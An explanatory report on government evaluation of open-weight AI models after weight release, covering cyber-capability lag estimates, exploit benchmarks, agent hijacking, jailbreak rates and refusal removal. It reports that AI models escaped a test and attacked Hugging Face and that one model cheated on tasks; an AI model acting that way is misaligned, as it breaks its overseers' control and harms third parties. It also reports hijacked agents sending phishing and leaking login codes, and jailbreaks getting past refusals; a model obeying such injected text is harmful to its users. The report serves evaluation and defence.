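# What testing open-weight AI models can still achieve after their weights are public

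## What changes once model weights are public

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model's output is useful, and they contain everything the model has learned. A model can have trillions of them. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, places its Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The software that uses the weights to produce answers is comparatively simple and easy to get, so anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

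The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus, keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send questions and receive answers but have no access to the weights.

Governments test both closed and open-weight models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in the United Kingdom do most of this work in public. Testing a closed model before its launch is useful because a bad result can delay the launch. Post-release evaluation is the testing of an open-weight model at or after the point where its developer can no longer withdraw it. It needs a different justification because it can't delay the release.

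### What downloading allows

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model on hardware they own or rent, without an account and without the developer's knowledge. They can change how the model behaves by training it further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. They can also share copies. Even at one byte per parameter, a model of 3 trillion parameters needs about three terabytes of memory, far more than a desktop computer has, but hosting companies can run a model that large and sell access to others. Moonshot released the weights of an earlier model, Kimi K3, under a licence that lets third parties run it on their own infrastructure, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

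Releasing weights has real advantages, which UK AISI lists in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its July 2026 comparison of open and closed models. An organisation can host an open-weight model privately, so no data goes back to the provider. It can adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for the computing. The provider cannot change or retire the model, so it is dependable to build on. Open weights also make collaboration easier, and some safety research requires them, including part of the work of UK AISI's Model Transparency team.

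Nobody can take an open-weight model away from people who have downloaded it, which helps criminals as well as firms with products to maintain. A developer that regrets a release can delete the files from its download page, post a corrected version or write a stricter licence for the next model, but none of these steps affects existing copies. UK AISI therefore treats the loss of control as permanent, and calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" where the model has dangerous capabilities.

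The Indian Express says more mildly that the developer has "less ability" to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards than it would with a hosted service. The two descriptions fit different users. Developers of open-weight models often also sell access through their own service, where they can still monitor traffic and close accounts. They can't do either when someone runs a private copy, and anyone planning a crime would have good reason to prefer a private copy.

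### Which safeguards survive

Developers build model-level safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests, such as requests for working malware. System-level safeguards are part of the service around the model. They include classifiers (separate programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content), account monitoring and user bans. They work only while the developer hosts the model.

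Once a model's weights are public, its system-level safeguards don't apply to anyone who runs their own copy. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared Kimi K3 with American closed models whose system-level safeguards were off, to measure the most those models could do. Ordinary customers of the American companies never get a model without these safeguards, but everyone who downloads an open-weight model does.

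Trained refusals are part of the published weights, so an unaltered copy will keep refusing, but anyone who holds a copy can remove them. UK AISI describes refusal training as often easily reversible for someone with access to the weights. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese developer, CAISI also concedes that a user who hosts an open-weight model can get round its safeguards, however well they resist clever prompting. Refusals may still put off a casual user, but they are a poor defence against a determined one.

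Giving a model a skill it never learned is harder than removing its refusal to use one it has. Moonshot tried to keep Kimi K3.1 Pro from learning cyber skills by removing cyber-related data from its training material. But fine-tuning may teach a model what its developer left out. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked but did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning.

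An adopter (a firm, agency or developer that runs an open-weight model or builds on it) can also put its own classifiers and monitoring around the model. These protect the adopter and its customers but have no effect on copies elsewhere. Still, an adopter might add them after reading a test result.

### What a test can still change

Before a release, the developer can respond to a bad test result by delaying, adding safeguards or cancelling. In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before deployment. A test of a closed model remains somewhat useful even after launch, because the developer can still tighten a classifier, cut off a group of users or withdraw the model.

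Once an open-weight model's weights are public, a test can only change what other people do. The weights may be released a little after the model launches. Kimi K3, for example, went online on 16 July 2026, with its weights due by 27 July.

The people who defend computer networks have the most obvious use for the results. Closed models have so far reached each level of cyber capability first, and open-weight models have followed. UK AISI calls the interval "preparation time", when defenders can act before the same capability is available without the same safeguards. Testing the newest open-weight model shows them how much of that time is left.

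Adopters worry instead that the model might harm them. It may be easy to attack through agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in a web page or an email make an AI agent act for an attacker. It may also have a political slant that its users would not notice.

Procurement officials decide which models public bodies may buy or use, and they could use test results as grounds for a ban. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the US government's buying, to support AI evaluation during procurement.

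Open-weight models also affect closed developers, several of which have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. If a freely available model can already do what a threshold describes, a company may ask how much its own restraint still achieves. This is a question about marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools.

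The makers of the next open-weight model can still decide what to leave out of it and whether to publish it. Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". To keep to such an aim, a company needs some way to measure where the frontier is.

### The two testers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established it as CAISI. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, dropping the word "safety" signalled a preference for rapid development, but the main job stayed more or less the same.

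CAISI was renamed again in 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed an executive order, published by the White House as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their reports, websites and correspondence. "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial", Trump said that morning, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name appeared in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* by 12 October, so the change almost certainly followed from the order. Agencies did not have to revise historical documents, and the reports on open-weight models still carry the name CAISI.

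NIST sets out the centre's duties in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In its work with American industry, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps write voluntary standards and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It is also meant to assess the capabilities of "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is to look for security weaknesses and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when given a particular input.

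NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* measured the model's skill at hacking, programming, science and mathematics. It also measured how often the model's answers in four languages agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and counted the model's downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers post open weights.

UK AISI defines its work by type of risk and has no comparable list of foreign concerns. In its first technical account, from May 2024, it described testing leading models for cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and for the strength of their safeguards. It has since added work on persuasion, fraud and whether models would sabotage the people overseeing them. Its interest in open-weight models is mainly in how far they lag behind closed ones, measured as the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open-weight model with similar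 test results. UK AISI has said it will keep tracking this lag.

### The tests so far

NIST and UK AISI both keep running lists of what they publish. Together with the individual reports, these give the following record of government work on open-weight models since September 2025:

- September 2025: CAISI publishes an evaluation of several models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.
- 12 December 2025: CAISI publishes its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released on 6 November.
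- April 2026: CAISI evaluates DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- July 2026: UK AISI publishes its comparison of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 with closed models, and discloses that it had tested earlier open-weight models internally during 2025.
- 17 July 2026: CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2, released on 16 June.
- 23 July 2026: UK AISI and CAISI publish their joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, four days before the deadline for the weights. They update it on 12 August.
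- 26 October 2026: UK AISI publishes its study of data filtering in open-weight protein models, which concerns a safeguard and involves no language model.

Every language model on the list is Chinese. OpenAI also has an open-weight model, gpt-oss, but the Kimi K2 Thinking report uses it only for comparison. The timing also affects what the results can achieve. CAISI published its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model's release and its findings on GLM-5.2 31 days after, by which time anyone who wanted a copy could have had one.

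By late November 2026, UK AISI had listed no test of an open-weight language model since Kimi K3, and NIST's page for the American centre still listed GLM-5.2 as its latest model assessment. UK AISI's next big cyber result, on 1 December, was for two closed OpenAI models (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, 2026).

On the American side the gap may be deliberate. In June, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed a claim from unnamed sources that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Two assessments of open-weight models still came out the following month, so the instruction either exempted Chinese models or did not take effect immediately. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that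 the centre had stopped publishing its research by 8 November. This slightly overstates the change, because on 24 November the centre asked for public comment on a draft about test methods, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "uplift" means how much a model helps a person do more than they could without it. But guidance on how to test is of little use to a defender or procurement official who wants to know about a particular model.

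The budgets are small by industry standards. The Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and both bodies test more than open-weight models. Even so, the money could go to testing closed models, where a bad result can still lead a developer to withhold or withdraw the model. Which potential users of a test of an open-weight model act differently because of it, and is that worth paying for?

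## How testing gives defenders time to prepare

The main argument for testing open-weight models is that measuring how long they usually take to catch up with closed models tells network defenders roughly how much time they have to prepare. In the months after a closed model gains a skill, defenders know what is coming, while most attackers can't yet use it freely. Defenders can use that time to fix software, replace old systems and search their own networks for weaknesses with the closed models.

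This argument holds only if the lag is fairly stable, because defenders are using a figure from past models to plan for future ones. Defenders also have to be able to use the time. UK AISI describes the period as one for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems", which many organisations don't have. For example, when Anthropic announced the closed model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it at first gave access only to a group of trusted defenders.

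### Measuring the lag

UK AISI chose two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for its July 2026 comparison with closed models because each may have been the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks. They cover skills such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites, breaking cryptography and working out how a program functions without its source code. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (A token is a word or part of a word, so the limit caps how much the model can read and write.)

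At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. When UK AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens per task, each model again matched the same older models.

UK AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts a long attack. The range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet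 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking.

The published lag of 4 to 7 months combines two separate estimates for GLM-5.2: 4 months on the short tasks and 7 months on the long attack on a cyber range. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by more than 7 months on the range. A firm worried about a complete break-in might care more about the longer figure. But UK AISI has more confidence in the short tasks, because it has many of them and only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks the hacking skill for the next step or just can't keep a long plan going.

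The lag between closed and open-weight models has shortened. UK AISI estimated it at 6 to 10 months, based on internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Even the shorter lag can leave a large difference in ability when closed models improve quickly. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* cites a UK AISI estimate that the length of hacking operations the best models can reliably complete doubles about every five months. At that rate, a model five months behind could complete operations only half as long.

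The study also found that the open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. The differences were similar on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. UK AISI rented the open-weight models from other hosting companies, so it may have paid different prices.

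UK AISI lists several limits to its results. It did not adjust its setup to get the most out of the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Its ranges have no security staff and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The results cover only hacking. Refusals hardly affected the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes declined a task, usually one that involved reverse-engineering a program, and UK AISI got past this by asking again.

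### Kimi K3

UK AISI had planned to run the same tests on Moonshot's Kimi K3 once its weights were public. Instead, it worked with CAISI to test the hosted version before the weights came out. According to NIST, the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small selection of tests.

One was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack, or exploit. The model might first make the browser crash. A better attempt lets it read and change the browser's memory, and then control what the program does next. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target.

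The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and the leading American closed models. The results come from NIST, except for GLM-5.2's failure to reach the last stage, which The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws with arbitrary code execution | Average step reached on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |
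| Kimi K3 | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| Leading US closed models | Significantly higher | 20 of 41 on average | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better than GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, but still far behind the closed models. In one of its ten attempts on the range, it completed all 32 steps, an important result that its average doesn't show. The two institutes concluded that it was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directed it to and gave it a way into the network. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. The range was deliberately built with a route for the attacker, which a real network may not have.

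These results meant that a small firm with a badly protected network had little or no time left to prepare. Browser makers still seemed to have some, because neither open-weight model could turn a known flaw into a complete attack.

### Putting different tests on one scale

CAISI also combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Percentages alone aren't enough for this, because a model that solves 60% of an easy benchmark may be weaker than one that solves 40% of a hard one, and two models may not have taken all the same tests.

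CAISI's method is inspired by item response theory, which comes from educational testing. It estimates a difficulty for every task and an ability for every model together, from the pattern of successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Two models can then be placed on the same scale even if they were tested on different tasks, as long as enough shared tasks and models link their results.

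On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, according to NIST. In the simplest version of the theory, this gives:

odds of success = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has odds of 1, or a 50% chance of success. A new model that scores 200 points higher has odds of 10^(200/400), or about 3.2. Its chance of success is therefore 3.2/4.2, or about 76%.

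The same 200 points have less effect on tasks that are very hard or very easy for the model. A 10% chance of success rises to about 26%, and a 90% chance rises to about 97%. So a difference in score doesn't directly measure a difference in danger. If the tasks that matter most to attackers are still far too hard for a model, even a large gain in score may add little danger.

Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than the other models' because CAISI estimated it from ExploitBench alone. CAISI used many more tests for the others, covering a wider range of skills. If Kimi K3 is unusually bad at attacking browsers, its score is too low.

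### Did open-weight models catch up on time?

The closed models that worried governments most, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, came out in April 2026 and made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had ever measured. Adding UK AISI's estimated lag of 4 to 7 months suggests that an open-weight model of similar ability would arrive between August and November 2026. UK AISI warned against this calculation, because it had estimated the lag from closed models released up to February, and the estimate did not show whether open-weight developers could reproduce the April jumps. Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, had been less cautious in June, when he said that open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026), a story about when they would match Mythos.

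Kimi K3 was released in July and fell well short. The next serious candidate was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. That assessment belongs on the previous section's list of government tests, although NIST's page for CAISI did not show it in late November.

On 29 September, Anthropic announced that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived" in the hands of the public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got round GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and gains from a comparison that makes its own safeguards look better, so its assessment needs outside support.

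The best support comes from an experiment by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. When a browser maker fixes a security flaw, the corrected code often becomes public before the update reaches users. An attacker can use the correction to find the flaw and attack people who still have the old version. Lee (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 did this to six releases of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

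A Russian article, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), describes how researchers used GLM-5.3 to develop an attack on Firefox. They gave the model the browser's version number and the public code changes made since that version. GLM-5.3 picked out the security fixes, chose the flaws it could use and combined them into an attack. To escape the browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, it found a flaw that nobody had made public. The finished attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop and could read a file from the victim's computer if the victim merely opened a web page. The researchers spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed.

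In July the two institutes had found no open-weight model that could finish an attack on part of Chrome. By the end of October one could finish an attack on Firefox, though not on Chrome. The Firefox result is better evidence than a score on a cyber range, because Firefox is real software with real protections.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was close to the April models but not clearly equal to them. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on another Epoch AI measure. If Barry counts from GLM-5.3's release, which came by mid-September, it matched closed models from March at the latest, just before Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular, a security company, gave the model 13 simulated attacks to carry out,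 based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but it never completed the other ten.

The tests of DeepSeek's newer models are harder to use. A Security, an Israeli company, built practice websites with 14 hidden flaws each and ran seven models inside its own attack software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models. GLM-5.3 averaged 86% and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. But A Security did not test Mythos Preview, and finding flaws in a website is only one part of hacking.

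Vals, a testing company, compared a DeepSeek model with OpenAI's Daybreak, a restricted closed model, in two simulated company networks. The DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks and Daybreak 81%, according to the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The article does not give the DeepSeek model's version, so the result can't be used to tell when that model arrived.

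Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due to be released by 4 November, is a less clear example because the company deliberately limited the model's hacking ability. Moonshot published its own scores, which nobody had independently verified when The Indian Express reported them.

The forecast was roughly right about the date. An open-weight model that could build serious attacks without help appeared about five months after the closed models that had first caused alarm, though it is less clear whether it fully matched them. A defender who had planned for September would have done well. But one success doesn't make the lag a reliable rule, because the result could easily have been different if Z.ai had released its model later or trained it on other material.

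### What the test of the open model adds

One objection to this use of testing is that tests of closed models already show defenders what is coming. Defenders would have known in April that AI could build complete exploits even if nobody had tested GLM-5.2. The later test adds an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It also confirms that the capability has arrived, but too late to help defenders prepare.

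UK AISI's test of two OpenAI models, published on 1 December 2026, supports this objection. UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with up-to-date protections and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security reports that a typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The network had no security team, and a setup error gave the models an easier start than intended. Still, this result teaches defenders much more about future attacks than a test of today's open-weight models would.

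The objection is right about the source of the warning, but a test of Astra alone can't show whether criminals will have something similar in three months or three years. That difference affects what is worth doing. A company should start applying updates faster straight away in either case. But replacing an old system that nobody can update may take most of a year and a large budget, so the company would want to know whether the danger will come before the work is finished.

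Tests of open-weight models also correct false alarms. Kimi K3 caused considerable panic in July, but the joint assessment showed that it was well behind the best closed models. Without that result, defenders would have had to rely on Moonshot's claims or on guesses. The tests also measure how much each attempt costs, which matters more when nobody can ban the owner of a private copy for making thousands of attempts.

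The extra information is useful but limited, and delay quickly makes it less useful. The lag study could help defenders prepare only for capabilities that closed models had in July and open-weight models still lacked, not for what GLM-5.2 could already do. To prepare for those capabilities, defenders need a recent estimate of the lag more than a detailed report on every new model.

### What defenders did with the results

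The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on computer security, has used the lag to warn them about future risks. When UK AISI published the Zero Energy results, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cited a lag of 4 to 6 months and concluded that "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities will likely become available in open models during 2027", Help Net Security reports. He told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

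UK AISI had warned in July against forecasts like Haigh's, which assume that open-weight developers will keep up with another large jump. His figure was also slightly shorter than the 4 to 7 months estimated in July, and AISI had listed no new lag study among its publications by 25 November. The NCSC may have seen unpublished results, in which case testing was influencing official advice in a way that outsiders could not check.

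His practical advice depended much less on the lag. He told organisations to install updates within hours rather than days, take unnecessary systems off the internet, replace systems they could not update or monitor, watch constantly for intruders and practise recovering from an attack. He described these as steps against any capable attacker, human or AI-assisted. They would have made sense even if open-weight models had been two years behind, though perhaps with less urgency.

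Britain's NCSC published guidance on the new models in April, three months before the lag study, so that advice can't have come from the study. UK AISI said in July that its findings "underscore" what the NCSC was already recommending. Expert Insights quotes a British official, Chichester, who said the government was using the best models to find flaws "that would have taken weeks or months to find". That is a good use of preparation time, but it depended on closed models and was a response to tests of closed models.

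The same applies to Project Glasswing, the largest known effort. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Anthropic says it expected other models to catch up because AI was improving so fast, and it did not need a measured lag to reach that view. Still, the project shows that a few months can be valuable when defenders have a strong model and a list of software to fix.

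Figueiredo reported in June that financial regulators were also seeking more information about the most advanced models, while a growing number of financial firms were getting access to Mythos. This shows concern about the closed models, which is a reason to care how soon open ones would follow. It doesn't show that any bank changed its defences because of the lag.

Epoch AI's researchers told Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about the flaw that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had used in a test to escape the sandbox, and Mozilla closed it in its 27 October release, according to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox*. The researchers also advised software makers to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them, and warned against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them.

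Unlike the government testers, Epoch AI attacked real software, and it found a flaw that the software's maker could fix within weeks. A score on a simulated network gives a defender nothing specific to repair. This example suggests that governments that want their tests of open-weight models to lead to action should spend more of their effort on widely used software and report what they find to its maintainers.

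### Open-weight models as tools for defence

Defenders can download open-weight models too. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response, according to a company blog post cited in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026). The attackers were closed models and the defender used an open one, which reverses the usual assumption in arguments about preparation time.

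People disagree about how much the episode proves. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't change its defences that fast. Both could be right, because Hugging Face has skilled engineers who can set up a large model during an attack, and few hospitals do.

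When a strong open-weight model is released, organisations without access to the best closed models also get better tools. Open-weight models can also be cheaper. In A Security's test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, although Infosecurity Magazine notes that a full scan would cost more. Ryan Krishnan, the head of Vals, thinks low prices give defenders a strong reason to choose open-weight models, according to the-geek.ru.

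Public tests could help defenders choose an open-weight model. A Security found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash strayed outside its assigned target more often than the other models, on at least 4.5% of its assignments. An attacker wouldn't mind this, but a company checking its own network doesn't want the model to touch someone else's. It is unclear whether any published test influenced Hugging Face's choice of GLM-5.2.

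### Biology

Preparation could matter even more in biology, where building defences takes longer than updating software. One defence is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus or toxin. If tests showed that open-weight models would soon help people with little training to make a pathogen, governments could use the time before then to require better screening.

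UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes an experiment in which people without scientific training wrote plans for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (uncertainty range 2.8 to 7.9). Writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, so this doesn't mean they could have made the virus.

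A measurement of how far open models lag behind closed ones in biology is still missing. The same report estimated a lag of four to eight months, but it based this on outside data about general performance. UK AISI's July study was about hacking, and UK AISI said that nobody should apply the results to other capabilities. Its list of publications up to late November 2026 contains no equivalent study for biology.

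In October it also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information, to see how much protection developers get by restricting access to the originals. If agents can do this well, a dangerous biological tool could spread soon after its developer describes it in a paper, even if nobody publishes the weights. Defenders would then have much less time than a comparison of open and closed models would suggest.

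## What testing tells the people who adopt a model

A test that comes too late to stop a release can still help adopters, because many of them choose a model months after it comes out. If the test finds a problem, they can pick another model, use a newer version of the same one, or keep the model and add their own protections.

An adopter wants to know about one particular model, whereas network defenders want to know when open-weight models in general will gain a skill. Developers often leave out the facts an adopter needs. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the centre's own results with the developer's. Z.ai had published coding scores but nothing on hacking ability, agent security or safeguards.

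A small firm would struggle to fill these gaps itself. It would have to rent enough hardware to run a very large model, build a mock office for the model to work in and write attacks against it. If a government does this once and publishes the results, every firm considering the model can use them. This is a strong argument for testing, as long as the results cover what adopters care about and reach them before they choose a model.

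### The DeepSeek evaluation

CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. It was the first comprehensive government comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

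The most important results for adopters were about agent hijacking. CAISI gave agents ordinary tasks in a simulated environment and counted how often they obeyed instructions planted in their data. It had earlier extended AgentDojo, a public framework for such tests, by adding attacks that tried to run code on the agent's computer, steal a database or send phishing emails automatically.

Agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and gave away login details. Ticong (2025) reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that R1 tried to send out the one-time codes used for two-factor login in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

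CAISI also tested jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models responded to 8%.

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models, though the rates were fairly low. Ticong reports that on one set of questions, 5% of V3.1's English answers and 12% of its Chinese answers agreed with misleading party talking points, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

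CAISI reported in 2025 that one American model did about as well as V3.1 across 13 benchmarks and cost 35% less on average. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro the following spring, it was more cost-efficient than the cheapest comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. An adopter relying on the 2025 report would have been wrong about relative prices within seven months.

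### The GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 for hijacking in two ways. It first collected 31 attacks from public sources and hid them in emails, calendar events and documents, with four malicious tasks for the agent to carry out. For each model and situation, it picked the attack that worked best on one set of scenarios and measured how well it worked on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

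In the second test, an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This test is closer to what a determined attacker would do, because developers can train a model to resist attacks that are already public. But the test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the instructions, so the ranking might change with more tasks and delivery methods.

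These results differ a lot from the DeepSeek results of nine months earlier. An adopter who concluded from the 2025 report that all Chinese open-weight models were easy to hijack would have been wrong about GLM-5.2.

An adopter also cannot judge a model's security from its general ability. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but far more often against some than others, and more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most secure models often worked on less secure ones too, while the reverse was less common. An attacker who has found a way to hijack a secure model may therefore need little extra work to hijack a less secure one.

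GLM-5.2's refusals depended heavily on how CAISI asked. The model refused most of the 30 requests that had a clearly malicious purpose, such as sabotage, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building working exploits without a stated criminal purpose. On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often and gave more detail than the American models CAISI tested, though it complied less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct.

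Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8". CAISI checked this with PortBench, an unpublished benchmark in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at this kind of task than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named.

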